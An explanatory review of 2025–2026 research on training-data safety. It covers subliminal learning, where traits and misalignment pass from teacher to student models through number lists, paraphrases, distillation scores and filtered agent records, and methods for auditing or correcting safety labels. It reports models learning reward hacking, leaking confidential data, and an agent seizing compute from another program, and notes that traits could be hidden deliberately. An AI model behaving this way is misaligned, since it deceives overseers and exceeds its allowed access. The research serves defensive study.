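The theorem has limits even when the weights match. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both explain that later training steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's. The theorem doesn't quite describe the owl experiment, because the instruction about owls changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. It fits the misaligned teacher better, since fine-tuning had changed that model's weights.

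Cloud and colleagues showed that the effect can last through a full training run in a small network that reads handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the procedure. The network has normal outputs for the digits and extra outputs with no meaning. The researchers trained the teacher to recognise digits. This also changed its extra outputs, although they were not trained, because they depend on the same inner layers. The researchers then trained a student with the same starting weights only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on meaningless synthetic images, such as random noise. The student could then recognise handwritten digits, although it had never trained on any.

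### Which traits pass through the numbers

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the places where teacher models with different traits would produce different numbers. These make up about 5% to 18% of the data, and the rest contributes little. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts or mixed data from several teachers. This is somewhat reassuring, because many real datasets combine several sources.

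In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how an instruction to a teacher model, such as "You love cats", affects a student trained on numbers the teacher generates. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed adjustment added to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar adjustment. When the researchers removed the adjustment from the teacher but kept the instruction, its numbers had almost no effect on students.

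The adjustment's effect on the original model helps to predict which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. A preference generally passed if adding the adjustment directly to the original model changed its stated favourite. For four animals, the adjustment had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences passed.

In the two models they tested, Hadley and Gultepe found instead that students of a teacher that had received an instruction acquired the preference but did not show the expected adjustment. The adjustment appeared only if the researchers had added a steering vector to the teacher. They still agree that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's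 Llama. If the effect had depended on meaningful associations between animals and numbers, the noise should have weakened it.

The student may also acquire a trait other than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with favourite colours, animals or cities. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, relative to each trait's probability before training. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. If harmful traits transfer in the same way, a developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

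### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences. They had a language model write 1,000 statements about subjects such as microscopes. A teacher model with a favourite animal then paraphrased each statement about 15 times, and another model scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the meaning. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words associated with the animal.

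The student was a copy of the teacher's base model, GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The table shows how much more often this student named the teacher's favourite than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
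| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

In the last column, the original sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to like dolphins more. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because paraphrases of the same insults by a teacher with no favourite left the student's preference almost unchanged, at 34.4% compared with 31.8% before training. Softer wording probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers found only seven dolphin paraphrases, 0.3% of those accepted, that softened or reversed the insult.

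Only two of the five preferences, those for dolphins and eagles, transferred strongly. These results are also more credible than the others because each appeared with two separate sets of sentences. The result for owls could easily be chance, and the small gains for elephants and wolves are less certain than their statistical tests suggest. Those tests account for differences between the 50 test questions but not for differences between training runs, which can be large in this kind of experiment.

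A filter based on meaning could hardly do better than this one, because the paraphrases meant the same thing whichever teacher wrote them. But liking dolphins is harmless, and nobody has shown that paraphrases can transmit misalignment when they are checked as strictly.

### When a teacher scores the student's own writing

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the training text. For each word, the researchers compare the probability the student gave it with the probability the teacher model gives it. If the student gave a word a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, training makes the student more likely to use that word, or less likely if the figures are reversed.

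In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment can pass through these scores. They made teachers by fine-tuning models on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students were the original, aligned models, trained on 240 harmless prompts about other topics. A language model then judged the students' answers to new questions and counted the coherent ones that were clearly misaligned.

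| Share of answers judged misaligned | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's filtered answers | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Student trained to match the teacher's full probabilities on those answers | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| On-policy student | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |
| Separate test: on-policy student, no filter | 39.3% | 36.8% | 34.4% |
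| Separate test: on-policy student, filtered | 39.6% | 37.6% | 33.8% |

For the last row, a judge checked every answer the student wrote and removed the misaligned or incoherent ones before training. It discarded 15% to 20% of the answers, but the student ended up about as misaligned as it did without the filter. So the misalignment didn't come only from training on the occasional bad answer.

The filter had little chance of working here, because it checked only the text, while the misalignment came from the teacher's scores. The student might write sensible advice, and the scores could still make a cautious phrase in it less likely next time. A "safe" label can therefore be correct for the text but not cover the part of the training signal that causes the harm.

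The result for plain fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The filter accepted answers that scored above 60 out of 100 for alignment, and the final test counted answers as misaligned only if they scored below 30. Some mildly bad advice may therefore have passed the filter, and the student may have learned from it.

Askin and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using reference solutions to maths problems, which couldn't contain bad advice from the misaligned teachers because the teachers hadn't written them. They trained Llama to match a teacher's probabilities for each word in the solutions. On average, 21.8% of Llama's answers to questions about medicine and sport were then misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The rate was 71.5% with the same teachers' own filtered answers to the ordinary prompts, so the choice of text still affects how much misalignment Llama picks up.

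Aligned teachers had the opposite effect, returning misaligned students to nearly their original rates even when the training text was itself misaligned. The earlier experiments with hidden triggers are a reason for caution, because those models also passed standard tests after training on good data.

### Agents trained on cleaned records

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested a filter on records of AI agents at work. Each record lists an agent's instructions, its actions and the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 records in which some of the agent's actions were harmful. In one, an agent meant to analyse students' work slows down another program to get more computing power for itself. Gemini then made a cleaned version of the dataset by removing the harmful actions.

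Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and on several harmless datasets for comparison. The table shows how often the models leaked confidential information in 1,000 runs of a fictional scenario.

| Training records | Leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
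| With harmful actions, written by Gemini | 24.9% |
| The same records after cleaning | 24.6% |

The cleaning made no measurable difference. Leaking rose by about 20 points after training on the cleaned data, but it also rose by about 11 points after training on Gemini's harmless records. At most about nine points of the increase can therefore come from whatever remained of the harmful version after cleaning.

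Dixit suggests that the instruction to write harmful behaviour affected the whole record, including the harmless steps. The tool names in the records gave no sign of bad intent, but the choice or order of the steps might have. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. It also tested leaking with only one prompt, so the exact rates could be quite different in another scenario. None of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

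Gemini and Llama are different models, so this is probably not subliminal learning in the sense of the theorem. *Subliminal learning across models* (Draganov et al., 2025) had already reported traits passing between unrelated models, but the content of the training text still gave some clues to the trait. For instance, a dataset intended to pass on a liking for Catholicism included an answer about gold. A more careful filter could remove such clues, although it isn't clear whether this would stop the effect.

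### The LoRA objection

Most of the experiments with open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction to each table of weights is the product of two much narrower tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning changes all 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000 numbers.

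In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. Afterwards, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Other preferences that transferred showed a similar rise and fall as rank increased, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

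The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen with its standard opening instruction, which tells it that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. When they tested it without that instruction, the rate for wolves never rose above 13.1% at any rank. The training had attached the preference mainly to the word "Qwen" in the instruction. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

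#### A reply with more data

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* repeats Nief and colleagues' experiment with the same model and disputes their conclusion. The original experiment used one learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, for every rank. With that setting, the new experiment produced the same curve as the original. With the best learning rate for each rank, subliminal learning also occurred at low ranks.

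High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data to transfer the preference. With 10,000 examples, about the number in most earlier studies, rank 256 and full fine-tuning had no effect at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, the preference transferred at every rank. As the dataset grew towards one million examples, full fine-tuning transferred it almost as strongly. The extra examples had to be new, since repeating 10,000 examples 40 times had less effect than using 25,800 different ones twice.

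In one of the full fine-tuning runs, the model didn't name cats as its favourite animal for roughly the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose throughout. A test that only counts answers could therefore miss a developing preference, which may explain some of the negative results. Differences in setup evidently matter too, because Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got students based on Llama 3.1 8B to name the target animal almost every time.

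The reply shows that LoRA isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the effect is robust. It covers only one model and a few animals, and it uses a million examples from a single teacher, which is a lot of data. The fine-tuning dataset Tulu-3-SFT-Mix is about that size, but it combines many sources, and Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing teachers mostly suppressed the effect. The effect seems most likely to matter when a company trains a new model mainly on the output of an older version of the same model. Someone could also use it deliberately to hide a trait in training data.

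#### Which results the objection affects

The table lists the training method behind each of the main results.

| Result | Training method | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem and digit network (Cloud and colleagues) | All weights | No |
| Number lists, OpenAI's models (Cloud and colleagues) | OpenAI's service, method undisclosed | Unknown |
| Number lists, Qwen (Cloud and colleagues) | LoRA, rank 8 | Yes |
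| Paraphrases (Gisler and colleagues) | OpenAI's service, method undisclosed | Unknown |
| On-policy distillation (Askin and colleagues) | LoRA, rank 32 | Possibly; no test with full fine-tuning |
| Agent records (Dixit) | LoRA | Possibly; no test with full fine-tuning |

Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how OpenAI's service fine-tunes models, although it produced the strongest and most consistent results. The objection also matters less in practice than the word "artifact" implies, because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA. Their customers could be exposed to the effect even if it never occurred with full fine-tuning.

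### Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training without passing on any trait from a teacher model. According to a 2026 MIT lecture, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small, benign-looking dataset can remove an aligned model's safeguards. According to Dixit, a 2024 publication by Qi and colleagues found that even entirely benign data does some damage, though less than openly harmful data.

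Ordinary fine-tuning data may teach harmful behaviour because it consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers. Training on it rewards the model for answering and gives it little practice at refusing. If so, every label in the dataset would be correct, and filtering out examples of refusals might make the problem worse.

Dixit's experiment provides newer evidence. All the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on the public dataset ToolACE, did worse than the original on tests of dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but not on general knowledge. The declines were similar for all of them, so the safety tests didn't distinguish the model that leaked information 7.3% of the time from those that leaked it about 25% of the time. The tests also don't measure refusals directly, so they show more clearly that the models became less safe in general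 than that they became less willing to refuse.

Image generators can also learn harmful behaviour from data that looks safe. In *No Safe Dose*, every model produced unsafe images more often after further training on images that four classifiers had labelled safe.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

A label can correctly describe an answer without reflecting how the model reached it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tests this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

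The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It did so 28% of the time. They then selected only honest solutions, using a language model as judge and reading many of the solutions themselves, which turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed. Each of the 146 examples in the final dataset included the model's reasoning and its program, but not the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

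After training on these examples, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the original instruction in the training data, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest solutions. Leaving out the instruction seems to have taught the model to think about passing the tests without being told to. Half of the reasoning texts contained a mention of the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong.

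Among other models, training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often before the training. Every model hacked more when the training data omitted the instruction than when it included it. The effect therefore can't be purely subliminal, and at least part of it probably comes from the content of the reasoning.

A person or a judge model could have found much of this reasoning by reading it, unlike anything in the number lists. The labels were accurate about the programs but didn't cover the reasoning, which the model also learned to imitate. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they tested it only on this kind of programming task. They also didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning accounts for the whole effect.

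## What it takes to check or correct imputed labels

People can estimate how much harmful data a filter let through by reading a random sample of what passed. Finding no harmful examples in a sample of about 3,000 is enough to put the rate of harmful examples in the filtered data below 0.1%. Several algorithms are designed to correct wrong labels with less reading, but most of them assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, which is usually not true of a filter's errors.

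### Reading a random sample

Suppose a share R of the filtered data is harmful. One random example is then harmless with probability 1 − R, and n random examples are all harmless with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when

n × ln(1 − R) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small R, ln(1 − R) ≈ −R, so R ≈ 3/n. If people judge n random examples and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the residual rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 depends on the confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, and becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence.

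An audit that finds a little harm can still give a useful bound, but it needs more readings:

| Residual rate to rule out | Readings if none is harmful | If one is harmful | If three are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

Developers should plan for the larger samples, because even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one harmful example 78% of the time. They also need to fix the sample size beforehand, since anyone who keeps drawing small samples will eventually get a clean one.

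At Jigsaw's rate, three judgements on each of 3,000 texts would cost $135. An audit of 500 items, the size of WildGuard's, could at best show that the residual rate is below 0.6%.

The same sample gives a lower limit on the filter's recall. Suppose the filter correctly removed 63,000 harmful examples and kept 918,400 examples. If fewer than 0.1% of the kept examples were harmful, the filter missed at most about 920, so its recall was at least 98.6%.

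Random sampling doesn't work for very rare and very serious material. The 2,236 links that LAION removed were about one in 2.6 million, and ruling out a rate that low would require checking almost eight million random items and finding none of the material. Matching files against lists of known material, as LAION eventually did, is the better method for such cases.

A sample with no harmful examples can also miss harmful material concentrated in one subject. The rule of three works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects in particular age groups, but n must then count only the examples from that subgroup. If 1% of the data concerns poisons, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 examples on poisons. If all 30 are clean, the developer can conclude only that less than about 10% of the material on poisons is harmful. A developer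 who is worried about particular subjects has to sample each one separately.

### Using the filter's scores

Most filters give each example a score, and harmful examples are usually more common just below the cut-off than far below it. Stratified sampling uses this pattern by dividing the data into score bands and sampling each band separately.

Suppose a million examples passed a filter and 100,000 of them scored just below the cut-off. If 6% of that group and 0.1% of the rest are harmful, the overall rate is 0.69%. Reviewers could estimate this rate by judging 500 random examples from each group and weighting the two results by group size. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 2,500 examples chosen at random from the full million. Reviewers would also find around 30 harmful examples in the group near the cut-off, enough to see what kind of text the filter misses.

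Stratifying loses its advantage if the reviewers find no harmful examples. The larger band could still be up to 0.6% harmful, which allows an overall rate of up to 0.54%. If the reviewers had instead read 1,000 examples from a simple random sample and found no harm, the limit would be 0.3%. Stratifying therefore helps to estimate a rate, but not to show that harm is nearly absent.

A filter that doesn't recognise polite requests as harmful may give them very low scores. Leaving the lowest-scoring examples unchecked, as ToxicChat's developers did after their trial, could therefore miss the harmful requests that are most important to catch.

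### When the judges miss harm

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before concluding anything from a count of zero. The same goes for reviewers of training data. If they recognise only a share s of the harmful examples they read, the harm they can find is sR and not R, and the limit becomes

R < 3 / (s × n)

In Yue's test on news comments, a single rater caught about 60% of the toxic ones. If a rater with that detection rate read 3,000 filtered items and flagged none, that would put the share of toxic items still in the data below 0.17%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 5,000 items with none flagged.

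The same raters also flagged 6.5% of harmless comments, which would be about 195 false alarms in a sample of 3,000. If 0.1% of the sample were harmful, that would add only two or three correct flags, too few to distinguish from chance variation in the number of false alarms. A second, more careful reader therefore has to check everything the first reader flags. This removes false alarms but can't recover harm that the first reader missed.

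Developers can estimate s by mixing known harmful examples into the sample and counting how many the judges catch. The planted examples need to be as subtle as the harmful text the filter misses, or the estimate will be too high. This is a particular risk when a language model does the judging, because it may overlook the same kinds of text as the filter.

### Confident learning

Some methods look for wrong labels without reading everything. One is confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab. Northcutt and colleagues describe the procedure, which for two classes works as follows:

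1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it score the rest, then rotate the parts until every example has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
2. Take all the examples labelled "harmful" and average the probability of harm that the classifier gave them. This average is the threshold for "harmful". Do the same for "harmless".
3. Count a "harmless" example as a likely error if its probability of harm reaches the "harmful" threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, go by the more probable class.
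4. Scale the counts to match the number of labels in each class, remove the likely errors and train the final model on what remains.

The thresholds matter because harmful text is rare, and a classifier may never assign it a high probability. If texts labelled "harmful" get an average probability of 0.3, an unflagged text with a probability of 0.35 counts as a likely error. A rule that picks the more probable class would leave its label unchanged.

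Confident learning estimates the rates of misses and false alarms separately, so it can handle labels that err in only one direction. But it needs examples of both classes, and developers who delete everything their filter flags no longer have any examples labelled "harmful".

The method's larger weakness is its assumption that errors depend only on the true class. A classifier trained on labels from the filter that catches 30 of every 100 polite harmful requests will give such requests a probability of harm of about 0.3. If blunt requests are easy to recognise and raise the threshold to 0.9, the method won't count any of the 70 misses as likely errors. The neighbour-based method of Zhu and colleagues has a similar limit, because most neighbours of a polite harmful request would be mislabelled too.

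### Treating unflagged examples as unknown

Learning from positive and unlabelled data starts from the idea that an example without a flag is unknown, not safe. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the best-known version. Let g(x) be the probability that text x gets a flag, which an ordinary classifier can learn from the data. Let c be the share of harmful texts that get one, in other words the filter's recall. If only harmful texts get flags, and every harmful text has the same chance of getting one, then

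probability that x is harmful = g(x) / c

A text gets a flag only if it is harmful and the filter catches it, so g(x) is the probability of harm multiplied by c.

An unflagged text then counts as partly harmful in training, with the weight

w(x) = [(1 − c) / c] × [g(x) / (1 − g(x))]

Suppose the filter's recall is 60% and it flags 30% of texts of a certain kind. Then 50 of every 100 such texts are harmful, and the filter flags 30 of those and misses 20. So 20 of the 70 unflagged texts are harmful, and w(x) is 0.29. Training uses each unflagged text twice, once as harmful with a weight of 0.29 and once as harmless with a weight of 0.71.

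Elkan and Noto tested a method that treats unlabelled records as unknown. They used a database that listed some of the proteins of a certain type, along with 4,906 unlabelled records from a general database. People had found that 348 of those records (7%) belonged on the list. The method produced better classifiers than the best earlier one.

Filtered training data fits the assumptions much less well, because filters raise false alarms and catch obvious harm more often than subtle harm. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most positive and unlabelled data has some selection bias of this kind.

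An automatic filter also breaks Elkan and Noto's way of estimating c, which is to average g(x) over the flagged examples. Their estimate works when chance decides which harmful examples get a label, but a fixed filter always gives the same text the same result. A good enough classifier could learn to predict the filter's decisions perfectly, so g(x) would be 1 for every flagged text. The estimate of c would also be 1, implying that the filter missed nothing. Developers therefore have to estimate recall by having people read unflagged examples, and a single recall figure still can't correct for the kinds of harmful text the filter misses more often.

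### Correcting preference pairs for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for swapped preference pairs without identifying them. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary DPO loss when a is the chosen response and b the rejected one, and let ε be the share of pairs that are swapped. Their method, robust DPO, replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

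To see why this works, let A be the loss for the true order of a pair and B the loss for the reverse order. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded order is right and the top line equals (1 − ε)A − εB. With probability ε, it is wrong and the top line equals (1 − ε)B − εA. On average, the B terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)A. Dividing by 1 − 2ε then gives A, the loss correct labels would have given.

The correction requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that the upper bound on the trained model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the guarantee for clean data therefore takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10%, and more than six times as many at 30%.

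The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that it is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, but tuning doesn't help if the errors cluster. Suppose a developer sets ε to 10%, but annotators picked the worse response in 70% of pairs about one subject. Without the correction, the wrong order gets a weight of 0.7 on that subject and the right order gets 0.3. The correction makes this slightly worse, changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, because it treats the minority of correct labels as the errors.

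A single flip rate also describes labels poorly when the errors are concentrated in one class. If 7% of a dataset is harmful and a filter catches 60% of the harmful examples with no false alarms, 2.8% of all labels are wrong, but the error rate is 40% for harmful examples and zero for harmless ones. No flip rate can correct the mistake of reading "chosen" as "safe" when both responses in a pair are harmful.

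### Sorting pairs during training

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) drops the single rate and uses the model being trained to determine how to treat each pair. It measures how far training has moved the model from its starting version towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If this margin is high relative to recent pairs, the method mostly keeps the label. If it is very low, the method mostly reverses the label, and if it is near the average, the method treats the pair partly as a tie and discourages a strong preference. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins mean little at first.

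To test the method, they swapped up to 30% of the labels at random and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often its answers beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. ROPO is a competing method that filters out suspicious pairs.

| Labels swapped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | "rDPO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 49.4% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 46.9% |
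| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 26.9% |

At 30%, PLC-DPO still beat ordinary DPO trained without the added errors. The last column may not test Chowdhury and colleagues' method, though. Chowdhury and colleagues abbreviate robust DPO as "rDPO", but Cho and colleagues' list of compared methods credits the baseline to a different 2024 paper.

The results come from 80 questions, so each has a sampling error of about 11 points either way. This error probably explains why PLC-DPO did best with 20% added swaps. PLC-DPO also won 66.9% of comparisons with no added swaps, so much of its lead doesn't come from correcting added swaps. With the same small model and no added swaps, it lost to ordinary DPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, winning 45.8% of comparisons.

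The bigger gap for safety labels is that Cho and colleagues swapped labels at random and measured general answer quality. They acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model and its starting version share a systematic error, which could happen if both learned from the same filtered data. They also warn against treating the method's weights as an audit of the dataset. A tie can mean that two responses are equally good or equally bad, so the method can't identify pairs where both are harmful.

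### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Other methods judge data by its effect on a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict this effect before training. A language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any bad patterns, and a second step scores how strongly these push towards each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. A simple statistical model combines each score with how often that misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs and how prone the target model already is to it. The forecasts reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that were simply asked for a prediction.

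The forecasts can also guide a filter. A classifier reads each example together with the forecast and removes those that show the predicted behaviour, and the process repeats until no forecast exceeds the level for harmless data. In one test, the planted examples included deliberately poor coding answers. One classifier caught 2% of these on its own, 9% with a more neutral prompt and still only 21% with the forecast.

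To see whether this makes a model safer, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's own filter. They then ran Petri, a test in which one model holds conversations of up to 30 turns with the trained model and another rates the trained model's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more concerning behaviour.

| Training data | Conversations kept | Rise in Petri score |
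|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| Classifier filtering | 891 | 0.12 |
| Forecast-based filtering | 756 | 0.09 |
| Random half | 500 | 0.21 |

Forecast-based filtering has the lowest figure, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that it beat no filtering. Its interval runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.40, and even the rise without filtering could be due to chance. In shorter conversations of up to ten turns, the rise was larger with forecast-based filtering (0.31) than without filtering (0.26).

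On a separate multiple-choice test, forecast-based filtering did not consistently beat removing the same number of conversations (244) at random. Random removal led to less misalignment in GPT-4.1 but more in two other models. UltraChat may contain too little harmful content for any filter to matter. When the researchers made 10% of the data flattering business advice, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

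### Tracing harm back to training examples

Attribution uses known harmful examples to find training data that would change the model in a similar way. Pan and colleagues compute a gradient for each training example, which describes how training on it would change the model's weights. They rank the examples by how closely their gradients match those of a few known unsafe ones, then remove the top 100.

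In a test with 97 planted examples from ToxicChat, attribution with Llama 3 placed 51 of them in its top 100, and WildGuard placed 46. With 65 planted examples from a different source, WildGuard found 59 and attribution found 57. The retrained models were safer after attribution in every comparison, but the test sets were tiny. On ToxicChat, Llama gave unsafe answers to 26 of 30 prompts after attribution, 27 after WildGuard and 28 with no filtering. Gemma improved more, with unsafe answers to 20 of 30 prompts after attribution and 24 after WildGuard.

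Attribution can also find problems that guard models have no category for. Pan and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary biographies and hid among them 150 that would teach a model gender bias. For Llama, 61 of the 100 biographies that attribution ranked highest were hidden ones, and removing all 100 narrowed the gap in how the model classified men and women from 0.16 to 0.14.

The method needs known examples of the harm. In the ToxicChat experiment, these came from Llama Guard 3's flags, so the method might have no examples to start from for a kind of harm that Llama Guard 3 never flags. The ranking also must be redone for each model, since influence scores from one model are a poor guide to another.

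### What each method costs and which view it serves

| Method | Main cost | What has to be true | View it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 3,000 readings for a 0.1% limit | Judges recognise most harm | Labels must be measured |
| Confident learning | Several training runs of a classifier, then checking of its flags | Errors depend only on the true class | Labels must be measured |
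| Positive and unlabelled learning | One classifier, plus a human estimate of recall | The filter catches all kinds of harm equally often | Labels must be measured |
| Robust DPO | Little beyond ordinary DPO, apart from tuning | Every pair has the same, known flip rate | Filtered data is safe enough |
| PLC-DPO | Little beyond ordinary DPO, apart from tuning | The model's margins reveal the wrong labels | Filtered data is safe enough |
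| Forecast-based filtering | A language model reads every example, often more than once | Bad patterns are visible in the text | Labels on single examples are not enough |
| Attribution | A gradient for every example, repeated for each model | Hidden harm resembles known harm | Labels on single examples are not enough |

The two DPO methods support the first view because they let developers keep using unchecked labels. A random sample can also support it if checking finds no errors. The last two methods only partly fit the third view because they predict or measure an effect on the model, but the remedy is still to delete individual examples. Forecasting also depends on reading the text, so it probably would not detect a trait hidden in number lists.

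For most developers, the random sample should come first because it takes little work and supplies the recall figure needed for learning from positive and unlabelled data. A similar sample of preference pairs would give the flip rate for robust DPO.

### Recording how each label was assigned

The simplest remedy is to store "not flagged" instead of "harmless" when nothing more is known. Next to each label, a dataset could record whether a person judged the example and, if not, which tool and version labeled it, along with the score and cut-off. For text that a model wrote, it could also name the model, which matters if traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model. These details take up a few words per example, and a script can fill in most of them while it assigns the labels. They are much harder to reconstruct later, especially once a tool such as Perspective has shut down.

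Such a record helps reviewers decide which labels to check, though it doesn't correct any. They could sample each rule's labels separately, starting with the rule that did worst in earlier tests, and relabel one group without changing the others.

Training can use the record as well. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a separate reliability for each annotator while the model trains, and a developer could treat each labelling rule as an annotator. If the model thinks the recorded order of a pair has probability q of being right, and the source is right with probability h, the label is correct with probability

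qh / [qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)]

Suppose the model gives the recorded order a 20% chance of being correct. If the label comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, it still has a 69% chance of being correct, so the method would usually keep it. If the source is right only 60% of the time, that chance drops to 27%, and the method would usually reverse the label.

Cao and colleagues report improvements of up to seven percentage points on a general test of answer quality, and further gains on a dataset with several real annotators. Cho and colleagues got a less favourable result, with RE-PO winning an average of 49.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A single reliability figure for each rule also wouldn't show whether the rule is less reliable on some subjects, so reviewers would still need to sample risky subjects separately.
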